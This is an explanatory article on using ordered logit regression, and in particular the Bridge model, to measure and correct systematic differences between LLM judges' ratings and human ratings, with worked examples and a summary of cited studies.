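# Measuring how LLM judges differ from human raters with ordinal regression

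## Ratings, latent quality and the ordered logit model

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, most often answers from other language models. Developers and researchers use LLM judges because expert grading is expensive, and they usually choose one by how well its grades agree with a sample of human grades. Agreement is never complete, and some of the difference is systematic. For example, a judge may grade more harshly than people do or give extra credit for length. Ordinal regression, a family of statistical methods for ratings that have an order but no fixed spacing, can estimate the direction and size of these differences.

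LLM judges mainly give absolute ratings or pairwise choices. For an absolute rating, the judge reads a prompt and one answer and returns a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. For a pairwise choice, it reads two answers to the same prompt and names the better one or declares a tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, also test a hybrid in which the judge sees both answers together and scores each one. Whenever the judge sees two answers together, they query it twice, once in each order, and average the results to allow for any preference for the first or second position. The human label is the rating or choice a person gives for the same answer or pair.

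### A judge and a human rater on decompiled code

An LLM judge and a human rater can agree on the order of answers but disagree widely about how far apart they are. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) contains a clear example. Ghidra, a decompiler, turns a compiled program back into C code, but with placeholder names such as "param_1" and no comments. A language model refined this output by adding descriptive names and explanations. A second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated both versions from 1 to 5, and one human rater who did not know the study's hypotheses rated 20 of the same pairs.

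| Mean rating | Human, raw | Human, refined | Human gap | Judge, raw | Judge, refined | Judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming clarity | 2.05 | 4.60 | 2.55 | 1.10 | 4.65 | 3.55 |
| Structural clarity | 3.65 | 4.25 | 0.60 | 3.15 | 4.50 | 1.35 |
| Comment usefulness | 1.45 | 4.90 | 3.45 | 1.00 | 4.85 | 3.85 |
| Overall usefulness | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The human's and the judge's ratings of overall usefulness had a Spearman correlation (ρ) of 0.77. This statistic compares only the order of the ratings and equals 1 when the orders match exactly. But the gap between raw and refined code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the human's. Most of the difference comes from the raw code, which the human rated as middling and the judge rated as nearly useless. The judge's overall rating for raw code was close to its ratings for names and comments, while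 the human's was closer to the rating for structure, so the two may have weighted the same qualities differently.

The sample is very small, with 20 pairs and one volunteer who had no experience of reverse engineering, and Asjad had not registered the comparison in advance. When the volunteer rated four of the pairs a second time, only a quarter of the ratings were the same, so single ratings are weak evidence. The difference in gaps is better supported, since it appeared in 17 of the 20 pairs and on all four questions, but the data do not show whether the human or the judge was closer to the truth.

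Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found the same difference between agreement on order and agreement on level in a far larger sample. They compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings by workers who reported experience in the occupation concerned, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 7 or more meant that the worker would accept the answer without edits. Every configuration ordered answers better than chance, but the median one agreed with the workers on only 63% of pairs, counting a judge's tie as half an agreement. The mean score was lower than the workers' for 29 configurations and higher for the other four. The workers rated 61.1% of answers acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. In Lyu and Thompson's example of how this can happen, a worker rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The orders match, but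 the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none.

### Noise, scale use and preference for a feature

Such disagreement can come from random noise, a different use of the scale, or a preference for some feature of the answer.

Noise is the variation in a rater's repeated ratings of the same answer. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a benchmark with human preference labels, gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Averaging repeated ratings reduces this noise but does not remove any systematic difference. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had a panel of 12 judges score student essays at least three times each and found that repetition made a judge's scores more stable but not more accurate.

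Raters who agree about the answers may still use the scale differently. Sunkavalli's judges all correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. On essays for a Brazilian school-leaving exam, however, their severity (a rater's tendency to give low ratings whatever the answer) differed by up to 219 points out of 1000. Other judges crowd their ratings into one part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10 and rejected answers only slightly lower, which produced many ties. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided the extremes and bunched their ratings near the middle. The choice of numerals also affects ratings. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), shifting the range of numbers on the scale, with the rest of the instructions unchanged,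 lowered normalised scores on the benchmark Arena-Hard by 7.5 points.

Raters who differ only in how they use the scale still put the answers in the same order, although some close calls can become ties. These differences cause problems when someone relies on the level of a score, as with a pass mark, an acceptance rate or the size of an improvement.

A judge's preference for a feature changes the order in which it ranks answers. If it gives credit for length regardless of content, it will rank some long answers above better short ones. Statisticians call a measured feature such as length, tone or formatting a covariate.

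Noise alone probably does not explain the decompiled-code result, because the judge's gap was larger in so many of the pairs. The judge may use the scale differently, giving middle scores only to code that is already readable, or it may give more weight to names and comments than the volunteer did. The twenty pairs cannot distinguish these explanations, because the refined version nearly always has the better names and comments.

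### Why average scores cannot separate bias from quality

Suppose a judge gives long answers an average rating of 4.2 and short answers an average of 3.6. The judge may be rewarding length itself, or the long answers may be better because they cover more of the question. In the second case, a judge that ignores length could produce the same two averages.

Comparing the judge's average ratings with human averages only partly shows whether the judge favours long answers. If people give the long answers an average of 4.0 and the short ones 3.7, the judge's gap is twice as large as theirs. The judge may favour length, or it may spread all its ratings more widely, which would double the gap between any two groups of answers.

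One way forward is to change an answer's length and control how its quality changes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes such a test with two kinds of pair. The first pairs an answer with an expanded version that adds words but no substance. The second pairs an answer with a truncated copy, so the longer answer is more complete. A judge that considers only length would prefer the longer answer in both. Three of the five judges favoured the expanded answers and also chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, which is consistent with a preference for length combined with some recognition of quality. Claude slightly preferred the unexpanded answers and chose the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time.

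Another approach leaves the answers unaltered and compares those that people rated equally. *AudioJudge* (2025) applied it to spoken answers, using pairs with tied ratings in which one transcript was at least five tokens (words or pieces of words) longer. Every model tested preferred the longer answer. This is better evidence than a raw average, but ratings are coarse, so two answers can tie even when one is slightly better. If the longer answer is more often the better one, part of the apparent preference for length is a response to quality. A closer comparison would hold fixed how good people find each answer on a continuous scale. Rating forms don't record this, so a statistical model has to infer it.

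Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* that corrections to a judge should be relative to human preferences if the aim is agreement with people. People may like a certain amount of detail or formatting too, and removing all credit for it would then make the judge agree with them less.

### The ordered logit

The ordered logit is a regression model for ratings in ordered categories. It assumes that each rating has a latent score $Z$, an unobserved number on a continuous scale that determines how likely each possible rating is. Each time a rater gives a rating, random noise moves the rater's impression up or down from $Z$. The noise follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of about 1.81. The cutoffs $\alpha_1 < \alpha_2 < \dots < \alpha_K$ divide the scale into $K+1$ intervals, one for each rating from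 0 to $K$, and the rater gives the rating whose interval contains the impression.

A rating falls below $k$ exactly when the impression falls below the cutoff $\alpha_k$. With logistic noise, the probability of that is $\sigma(\alpha_k - Z)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The probability of any single category then follows by subtraction:

$$
P(Y=k) =
\begin{cases}
\sigma(\alpha_1 - Z) & \text{if } k = 0,\\
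\sigma(\alpha_{k+1} - Z) - \sigma(\alpha_k - Z) & \text{if } 0 < k < K,\\
1 - \sigma(\alpha_K - Z) & \text{if } k = K.
\end{cases}
$$

The formula depends only on the distances between $Z$ and the cutoffs, so the zero point of the latent scale is arbitrary. Raising $Z$ by one unit multiplies the odds of a rating at or above any given category by $e$, about 2.72.

Take a scale from 0 to 2 with cutoffs at −1 and 1. The probabilities for four evenly spaced latent scores are:

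| Latent score | Rating 0 | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.86 |

Each row is one unit higher in latent quality than the row above it, but the mean rating rises by 0.38, then 0.30, then 0.18. The increases shrink because the scale has a maximum and good answers are already rated close to it.

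The model separates noise, scale use and feature preference. Noise is the random variation around $Z$. Scale use lies largely in the cutoffs, which may differ from rater to rater. A preference for a feature such as length shifts $Z$ itself, so two answers of equal quality get different latent scores if one is longer. Maia Polo and colleagues' Bridge model estimates how such preferences shift an LLM judge's latent scores relative to those of human raters.

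Cutoffs alone can make the gap between two answers' mean ratings larger for one rater than for another. For example, two raters might both give one answer a latent score of 1 and another a latent score of 3. With cutoffs at −1 and 1, the first rater's mean ratings are 1.38 and 1.86, a gap of 0.48. The second rater is stricter, with cutoffs at 1 and 3, and has mean ratings of 0.62 and 1.38, a gap of 0.76, which is more than 50% larger.

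### Treating ratings as evenly spaced numbers

An ordinal scale only puts its categories in order. On an interval scale, equal differences between the numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured, as with temperature in degrees Celsius. Anyone who uses an average rating to measure quality treats an ordinal scale as an interval scale.

The table shows one way this goes wrong. Suppose a feature raises every answer's latent score by one unit. The mean rating then rises by 0.38 for an answer with a starting latent score of 0, but by only 0.18 for one that starts at 2. An analyst comparing mean ratings would conclude that the feature matters less for good answers, even though its effect on the latent score is the same for every answer.

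Averaging ratings can even reverse the order of two systems. Suppose one system gives two answers with latent scores of 1 each, and another gives one answer at −1 and one at 4. The second system has the higher mean latent score, 1.5 against 1. With cutoffs at −1 and 1, however, its answers get mean ratings of 0.62 and 1.95, an average of 1.28, while the first system averages 1.38. The excellent answer's mean rating is close to the top of the scale, so its high latent score raises the average less than the poor answer's low score reduces it. Collecting more ratings of these four answers would only make the reversed order look more certain.

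Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that treating ordinal ratings as evenly spaced numbers can lead to false alarms, missed effects and reversals of the true order of two means. Averaging several ratings did not fix the problem. In the three psychology journals they surveyed, every article that mentioned a Likert scale (the agree–disagree format) and analysed ordinal data used methods for interval data. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), leaderboards of language models routinely do the same.

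The error is more serious for some purposes than for others. As long as one rater's cutoffs stay fixed, the mean rating of a single answer always rises with its latent score, so the mean can still show which of two answers that rater prefers. Wang and colleagues tested this use with judges that assign a probability to each possible score, comparing the average score under those probabilities with the single most likely score. In 92 of 120 comparisons, the average was better at picking the answer people preferred, partly because the most likely scores of two answers were often tied. The error becomes a problem when an analyst compares the sizes of gaps, pools answers of very uneven quality, or compares raters with different cutoffs.

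Ratings with the same mean can also have different distributions. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the judges that Lyu and Thompson tested, averaged only 0.12 points above the workers on a nine-point scale. But its ratings clustered near the acceptance threshold, and it overstated the share of acceptable answers by 17.3 percentage points. The ordered logit predicts the probability of every category, so an analyst can check it against the whole distribution of ratings.

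The unit of the latent scale comes from assuming logistic noise with the same spread for every answer. If real impressions vary in some other way, or vary more for some answers than for others, equal steps in $Z$ may not be equal steps in quality.

### Choices between two answers as three-level ratings

The same formula covers pairwise choices. Maia Polo and colleagues code a win for answer A as 0, a tie as 1 and a win for answer B as 2. The latent score then measures how much better the rater finds B than A, and it is negative when the rater prefers A.

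On this reading, the first row of the table describes two equally good answers, which tie 46% of the time and each win 27% of the time. In the third row, B is better by two units and wins 73% of the time. The distance between the two cutoffs reflects how readily the rater declares a tie. The cutoffs' position can capture a preference for whichever answer comes first. If the cutoffs move from −1 and 1 to −0.5 and 1.5, A wins 38% of the time and B wins 18% when the two answers are equally good.

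If the rater cannot declare a tie, only one cutoff remains and the model becomes ordinary logistic regression. If the latent score is also the difference between the two answers' individual scores, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players or systems from paired contests.

A pairwise choice shows which answer a rater prefers, but not whether either answer is good. As Lyu and Thompson point out, a Bradley–Terry analysis therefore cannot by itself show what share of answers meet a fixed standard.

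### Origins of the method

The statistical methods are much older than LLM judges. In 1957 John Aitchison and Samuel Silvey studied the ordered probit, which has the same structure as the ordered logit but assumes normal noise and usually gives very similar results. In 1980 Peter McCullagh set out a general class of regression models for ordinal data, which use the order of the categories without requiring the analyst to assign a number to each. One of them, the proportional odds model, is the ordered logit under another name. Agresti (1989) explained the new methods to research psychologists. Models of latent quality for several graders grew out of a related problem, disagreement among expert readers of essays. Valen Johnson published such a model in 1996 in work on automated essay grading. It gives each essay one underlying quality and each grader a separate set of cutoffs, so a strict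 grader and a lenient one can perceive the same quality but give different marks. A dataset from Johnson's later textbook with James Albert is still used as a teaching example. According to R Documentation's *Essay data*, five experts each graded the same 198 essays on a ten-point scale, and the file also includes average word length, a covariate that an analyst can test against the grades.

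## How Bridge links a judge's ratings to human ratings

Bridge consists of an ordered logit for human ratings, another for the judge's ratings, and a linear equation that connects the two latent scores. Maia Polo and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. Developers often have a judge's ratings for many answers but human ratings for only some of them. With Bridge, they can use the answers that have both to estimate how the judge's ratings differ from human ratings, and then predict how people would rate the rest.

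### The model

Write $p_k(\text{cutoffs}, Z)$ for the ordered logit probability of rating $k$. For each answer, the human label $Y^h$ and the judge's rating $Y^l$ follow

$$
P(Y^h = k) = p_k(\alpha, Z^h),
$$

$$
P(Y^l = k) = p_k(\eta, Z^l), \qquad Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X.
$$

The human latent score $Z^h$ represents how good people find the answer, and $X$ holds the answer's covariates. The term $\gamma^\top X$ is a weighted sum of these covariates, such as $\gamma_1$ times the answer's length plus $\gamma_2$ times its amount of bold text.

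The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly the judge's latent score changes with the human latent score. With $\beta = 2$, a one-unit rise in the human score raises the judge's score by two units. This multiplies the judge's odds of giving a rating at or above any category by 7.39, while a human rater's odds are multiplied by 2.72. The logistic noise has the same spread for both raters, so a judge with a large slope separates good answers from bad ones more consistently than a single human rater does.

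The gap coefficient $\gamma$ is how far a one-unit increase in a covariate $X$ moves the judge's latent score when the human latent score stays the same. Suppose $X$ is an answer's length, in standard deviations from the average, and $\gamma = -0.5$. If people like two answers equally and one is a standard deviation longer, the judge's latent score for the longer one is half a unit lower.

A negative gap coefficient for length means that the judge gives less credit for length than human preferences would imply, though it may still score longer answers higher. For example, if people rate the longer of two answers 0.4 units higher and $\beta = 2$, this raises the judge's latent score for that answer by 0.8. The gap coefficient subtracts 0.5, so the judge still scores the longer answer 0.3 higher.

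Gap coefficients are in units of the judge's latent score, and dividing by $\beta$ converts them to units of the human one. In the example, $-0.5/2 = -0.25$, so an extra standard deviation of length has the same effect on the judge as a fall of 0.25 in the human latent score. The conversion is useful for comparing judges because two judges can differ from people in the same way but have different coefficients. If one judge's latent scores are twice as spread out as the other's, its slope and gap coefficients will also be twice as large.

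The cutoffs, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ for people and $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ for the judge, determine how latent scores become ratings. A severe judge has cutoffs that are high relative to its latent scores, and a judge that avoids extreme ratings has its lowest and highest cutoffs far apart. All human raters share one set of cutoffs, so the model treats any difference between a strict person and a lenient one as noise. The cutoffs also don't depend on the covariates. A feature such as length can therefore push the judge's ratings up or down, but the model can't represent a judge that gives more extreme ratings to long answers.

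The equations are the same for pairwise choices, but each covariate is answer B's value minus answer A's. A positive gap coefficient for bold text then means the judge favors the answer with more bold text more strongly than people do.

Maia Polo and colleagues point out that the human labels could be a consensus of several annotators, or some other reference, instead of individual ratings. The gap coefficients would then measure the judge's departures from that reference.

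The linear equation has no error term, so the judge's latent score depends only on the human latent score, scaled by $\beta$, and the covariates. If two answers have identical covariates and $\beta$ is positive, the judge and people must rank them the same way on the latent scale. Real judges surely violate this assumption, but it makes the model easy to fit.

### The logit trick

$Z^h$ is unobserved, and each answer's $Z^h$ can't be estimated reliably from a single human label. If a person rates an answer 4 out of 5, the latent score may be near the middle of the interval for 4, or well outside it with unusually large noise.

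The judge's latent score is much easier to find than the human one, because anyone with access to the judge can learn how probable each possible rating was as well as the rating it gave. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore calculate the judge's latent scores first and then infer the human latent scores from them, a procedure they call the logit trick.

The procedure begins with the judge's probability for every rating of every answer, $\hat p_{ik}$ for answer $i$ and rating $k$. The next step is to find a latent score for each answer, and one set of judge cutoffs for all of them, that reproduce those probabilities as closely as possible. They choose the values that minimise the sum of absolute differences,

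$$
\sum_i \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left| \, p_k(\eta, Z_i^l) - \hat p_{ik} \right|, \qquad \eta_1 = 0,
$$

where setting the first cutoff to 0 settles the arbitrary zero point of the scale.

If a judge gives ratings 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.18, 0.44 and 0.38, the log-odds of a rating below 1 are $\ln(0.18/0.82)$, about −1.5, so the latent score lies 1.5 units above the first cutoff. With that cutoff at 0, $Z^l = 1.5$. The probability of a rating below 2 is 0.62, which has log-odds of about 0.5, so the second cutoff lies 0.5 units above the latent score, at 2.

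One answer's probabilities therefore determine both its latent score and the second cutoff, but another answer may imply a different cutoff. If the judge's probabilities for that answer are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, the two log-odds are −2.2 and 0, so the cutoffs would have to be 2.2 units apart instead of 2. Because all answers share the same cutoffs, the model can't fit both answers exactly.

BigGen Bench, one of the two benchmarks in the Bridge experiments, has 2,780 human-rated answers on a five-level scale. The judge's five probabilities for each answer must sum to 1, so four are free, which makes 11,120 across all the answers. The procedure tries to match these with 2,780 latent scores and three adjustable cutoffs. A poor match would suggest that the ordered logit does not describe the judge well, and an analyst can check this before collecting any human labels. When the judge has only two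 options, the match is exact, and $Z^l$ is the log-odds of the higher one.

Human labels enter at the next step. Rearranging the linear equation gives

$$
Z^h = \frac{1}{\beta} Z^l - \frac{1}{\beta} \gamma^\top X,
$$

and putting this into the equation for human ratings gives

$$
P(Y^h = k) = p_k(\alpha, \; b Z^l + c^\top X), \qquad b = \frac{1}{\beta}, \quad c = -\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.
$$

The human latent score no longer appears, leaving an ordinary ordered logit regression with human labels as the outcome and $Z^l$ and $X$ as the predictors. Standard software can fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed labels most probable. The unknowns are the human cutoffs, $b$, and one coefficient for each covariate, so their number does not grow with the number of answers.

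The last step recovers the quantities of interest:

$$
\beta = \frac{1}{b}, \qquad \gamma = -\frac{c}{b}.
$$

Each gap coefficient therefore equals the coefficient on its covariate divided by the coefficient on the judge's latent score $Z^l$, with the sign reversed. For example, if the regression coefficients are 0.5 on $Z^l$ and 0.25 on length, then $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = -0.5$.

The gap coefficient has the opposite sign from the regression coefficient. A positive regression coefficient on length means that, among answers to which the judge gives the same latent score, people rate the longer ones higher. The judge therefore gives less credit for length than people do, so its gap coefficient is negative.

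The model expresses the judge's latent score as a function of the human latent score, but the regression predicts human labels from the judge's latent score. These two directions are equivalent only because the linear equation has no error term.

### Correcting one rating

The numbers above are enough to correct a rating. The judge's cutoffs are 0 and 2, and its latent score for the answer is 1.5. The slope is 2, the gap coefficient for length is −0.5, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than average, so $X = 1$. The human latent score is then

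$$
Z^h = \frac{1.5 - (-0.5)(1)}{2} = 1.0.
$$

If people's cutoffs are −0.5 and 1, their probabilities of giving ratings 0, 1 and 2 are 0.18, 0.32 and 0.50, so the corrected prediction is 2. The judge's most likely rating was 1.

The size of the correction depends on the answer's length, even when the judge's probabilities are the same:

| | Latent score | Rating 0 | Rating 1 | Rating 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
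| Judge | 1.50 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Human, length one standard deviation above average | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Human, average length | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Human, length two standard deviations below average | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Most of the change from 1 to 2 would occur even for an answer of average length, where the covariate term is zero and the top rating is already the most likely human rating. People's cutoffs are 1.5 units apart and the judge's are 2 apart, so people's middle category is narrower and they use it less. The human latent score is also only 0.25 below the top cutoff, compared with 0.5 for the judge. The extra length raises the human latent score by 0.25, to the cutoff, where the probability of the top rating is one half.

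The new category makes the correction look larger than it is. The mean rating rises only from 1.20 to 1.32, because the judge already gave the top rating a probability of 0.38. Whether the correction matters depends on how the developer uses the ratings, since it would change a count of top-rated answers more than it would change an average.

The calibration-only version of Bridge sets every gap coefficient to zero, so answers with the same judge latent score get the same prediction whatever their length. As long as the slope is positive, this version keeps answers in the order of their latent scores, and only adding the covariates can change that order. In the table, the long answer and the very short one have the same judge latent score, but the full model predicts that people would prefer the long one by 0.75 units.

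### Reading the judge's probabilities from its tokens

Everything so far requires the judge's probabilities, and there are two main ways to get them. The way that takes less computation is to read them from the language model. A language model writes one token at a time, and before writing each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt tells the judge to reply with only a rating, the probabilities it computes just before writing the rating are the probabilities of the ratings. Many interfaces return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities.

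Several tokens can express the same rating, for example the digit 4 with and without a space in front, so their probabilities have to be combined. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies yes-or-no verdicts on models' reasoning, adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express the same verdict and divides by the total for all valid verdicts. The same calculation works for ratings. Suppose the tokens for 4 have a combined probability of 0.60, those for 5 have 0.20, those for 3 have 0.10, and words that are not ratings have the remaining 0.10. Dividing by 0.90, the total for valid ratings, gives 0.67 for 4, 0.22 for 5 and 0.11 for 3.

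These probabilities contain much more information than the judge's rating alone. A judge that is 51% sure of a yes and one that is 99% sure will usually both answer yes. Ratings alone produce so many ties that *Auditing the Judge* leaves them out of its main comparisons. For Bridge, the rating alone would be nearly useless because it would leave $Z^l$ almost as uncertain as $Z^h$.

Reading the token probabilities takes only one query per answer, but some interfaces don't report all of them. The commercial interface in *Auditing the Judge* returns at most the 20 most probable tokens. The missing tokens will rarely matter on a five-point scale, but on a scale from 0 to 100, most of the ratings could be missing. The bigger drawback is that the judge must rate the answer without first writing out any reasoning.

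### Sampling the judge repeatedly

Maia Polo and colleagues ask the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a rating, repeat the query 50 times, and count how often each rating comes up. This doesn't require token probabilities, so it works with any judge that returns text.

Fifty draws give only rough probabilities. If a judge chooses one of two options 40% of the time, the observed share will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, or about 0.3 on the latent scale. An option with a probability of 2% will be missing from more than a third of such samples. If all 50 draws give the top rating, no finite latent score can match the estimated probabilities, because every finite score gives the other ratings some chance. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore smooth the estimated probabilities by 0.01, so that none is zero.

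When the judge gives an answer the same rating every time, the latent score depends largely on the smoothing constant that the analyst chose. If smoothing leaves a total probability of 0.02 for everything below the top rating, the latent score is about 3.9 units above the top cutoff, compared with about 6.2 units if it leaves 0.002. Fifty identical ratings are compatible with both scores.

Sampling is also expensive, since 50 draws for each of the 2,780 answers in BigGen Bench produce 139,000 written judgments per judge. Maia Polo and colleagues found this too costly for OpenAI's GPT models, so they used log-probabilities instead. They used sampling for the open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Selene-1-Mini and Prometheus 2) because, they argued, reasoning generally improves these models' judgments. To keep the judges comparable, they kept only the items for which every judge produced at least 25 valid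 ratings within 1,000 tokens of output, which removed up to 10% of each dataset.

The split makes it harder to compare the two groups of judges. For pairwise choices, the prompts also came from different benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2.0 for log-probabilities and Arena-Hard for reasoning. The Arena-Hard prompt has five options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which the researchers merged into three by adding up the probabilities on each side. If GPT-4.1 has a smaller gap coefficient than Llama, the reason could be the model, the reasoning or the prompt.

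The judge's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, also affects the latent scores. When the judge chooses between two single tokens without reasoning, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so the latent scores, the slope and the gap coefficients all double. The ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ and the predictions for people stay the same. With reasoning, the effect is less regular because temperature also changes which arguments the judge writes.

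### Why a single chain of reasoning is not enough

Bridge requires the probabilities of the judge's ratings over all the chains of reasoning the judge might write. Letting the judge reason once and then reading the token probabilities of its rating would keep the benefits of reasoning and take little compute, but those probabilities would apply only to that one chain.

For example, a judge that must accept or reject an answer might miss a subtle mistake in 80% of its chains of reasoning, and then accept the answer with probability 0.95. In the other 20% it would find the mistake, and then accept with probability 0.05. Overall it would accept 77% of the time, which corresponds to a latent score of 1.21, but any single chain would give a latent score of either 2.94 or −2.94.

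Averaging over many answers does not fix this. With chains drawn at random, the probabilities would be right on average, because 0.95 in four cases out of five and 0.05 in the fifth average to 0.77. But the latent scores would average 1.77, almost one and a half times the correct value, because log-odds are not a linear function of probability. If the judge always wrote its most likely chain, the latent score would be 2.94 every time.

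Wang and colleagues compared the spread of a judge's probabilities with and without a brief explanation before the rating, using one chain of reasoning for each judgment. When GPT-4o scored single answers from RewardBench, a benchmark of human preferences, on a nine-point scale, the average standard deviation was about 0.3 points with the explanation and 0.8 without. The spread was smaller with reasoning in all 12 comparisons, which covered two models, two datasets and three formats. For GPT-4o's pairwise choices on RewardBench, it fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

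Some of the narrowing may be justified, since a judge that thinks an answer through might have good reasons to be more certain. Its probabilities would then be narrower even after 50 chains. The accuracy results of Wang and colleagues suggest that this doesn't explain all of the narrowing. When they used the average score under the judge's probabilities, the judge picked the answer people preferred more accurately without reasoning than with it in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, scoring answers one at a time, was 79.3% accurate on RewardBench without reasoning and 72.7% accurate with it.

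This result is some evidence against the claim that reasoning generally improves open models' judgments, since Llama 3.1 8B was one of the Bridge judges. It doesn't refute the claim, because Wang and colleagues read the probabilities after a single reasoning chain instead of averaging over many. Averaging over fifty chains would restore much of the lost spread. The effect of reasoning also depends on the format. When the judge had to name the better of two answers, the smaller models were much less accurate without reasoning. Prometheus 2 7B's accuracy on the benchmark MT-Bench, for example, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Developers who can run both methods would benefit from testing them on a few human-labelled answers before choosing.

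### Categories without an order

Some judgments are categories with no natural order. A judge might label answers as correct, incomplete or off topic, and nobody could say whether "incomplete" lies between the other two. Maia Polo and colleagues describe a version of Bridge for such cases, based on multinomial logistic regression. One category serves as the baseline, and each of the others has a latent score that measures how probable it is relative to the baseline. For category $j$, with category 0 as the baseline, the judge's latent score is

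$$
Z^{l(j)} = \ln \frac{P(Y^l = j)}{P(Y^l = 0)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j Z^{h(j)} + \gamma_j^\top X.
$$

There are no cutoffs, so $\alpha_j$ is now an intercept. It captures any general tendency of the judge to use category $j$ more or less often than people do.

The judge's latent scores are easier to calculate than in the ordered model, because the logarithm gives them directly, without any minimisation. In the worked example, the judge's probabilities of 0.18, 0.44 and 0.38 give latent scores of 0.89 for category 1 and 0.75 for category 2. The analyst then rearranges the equation as before and fits it to the human labels by maximum likelihood.

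The multinomial version also works for ordered ratings, and it can represent some patterns that the ordered model cannot. For instance, a judge may declare more ties than people do when answer B is much longer than answer A. The multinomial version can represent this because ties have their own gap coefficient, whereas in the ordered model the difference in length can only shift the judge towards A or B.

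The extra flexibility requires more parameters. With five ratings and no covariates, the regression on human labels has five unknowns in the ordered model (four cutoffs and a slope) and eight in the multinomial model. With ten covariates, they have 15 and 48. The multinomial results are also harder to summarise because length has four gap coefficients, which may have different signs. Both models predicted human labels well in tests by Maia Polo and colleagues, who usually favour the ordered model for ordered ratings because it is simpler and easier to interpret.

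### Continuous ratings and long scales

On a scale from 0 to 100, the ordered model would need 100 cutoffs for people and another 100 for the judge, and many ratings would hardly ever occur. For long or continuous scales, Maia Polo and colleagues propose modelling only the average rating. If the scale runs from 0 to $K$, then

$$
E[Y^h] = K \sigma(Z^h), \qquad E[Y^l] = K \sigma(Z^l), \qquad Z^l = \alpha + \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X,
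$$

where $E$ stands for the expected, or average, rating of a given answer. The function $\sigma$ keeps the averages within the scale. A single intercept $\alpha$ replaces all the cutoffs, and when the slope is 1 a positive value means that the judge is more lenient than people.

The analyst finds the judge's latent score by taking the judge's average rating for the answer, from token probabilities or repeated sampling, and inverting the formula. An average of 80 out of 100 gives $Z^l = \ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. If $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and the covariate term is zero, the human latent score is 0.89, and the predicted human average is 71. The analyst can then estimate the coefficients by non-linear least squares, choosing the values that bring the predicted averages closest to the human ratings.

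This version is much simpler, but it no longer predicts the probability of each rating. A developer who only wants the average human rating doesn't need those probabilities. The average alone isn't enough to work out what share of answers people would rate above 70, because an answer that everyone rates 71 and one that splits people evenly between 50 and 92 both average 71.

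## Comparison with raw scores and logistic regression

A developer who has a few human labels could use them to fit Bridge, to fit a simpler correction, or to add examples to the judge's prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues compared how well each option predicts human labels for new answers.

### The prediction experiment

Their six judges were three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) and the open models Llama 3.1 8B, Selene-1-Mini and Prometheus 2. The judges rated the BigGen Bench answers on five levels. They also chose between pairs of answers to 5,000 single-turn queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie.

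Maia Polo and colleagues kept 20% of each dataset for testing and fitted the corrections on 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 labelled items drawn from the rest. They repeated this with ten random seeds and averaged the results over the judges. On BigGen Bench, they put all the answers to a prompt in the same part of the split, so no test prompt was used for fitting. They used the calibration-only version of Bridge, in both ordered and multinomial forms, because gap coefficients are hard to estimate from so few labels.

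The researchers compared their method mainly with the judge's raw probabilities and with a multinomial logistic regression, which predicts the human label from those probabilities using a separate set of coefficients for each category. In a smaller test, they put the labelled items into the judge's prompt as examples.

They measured performance in three ways. Accuracy is the share of test items for which the method's most probable category matches the human label.

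Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability that the method gave to the label the person chose. In the earlier worked example, the judge gave the top rating a probability of 0.38, and the correction raised this to 0.50. If the person gives the top rating, the cross-entropy for that answer falls from 0.97 to 0.69. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the method gives the person's choice a probability of 0.01, the cross-entropy for that answer is 4.6.

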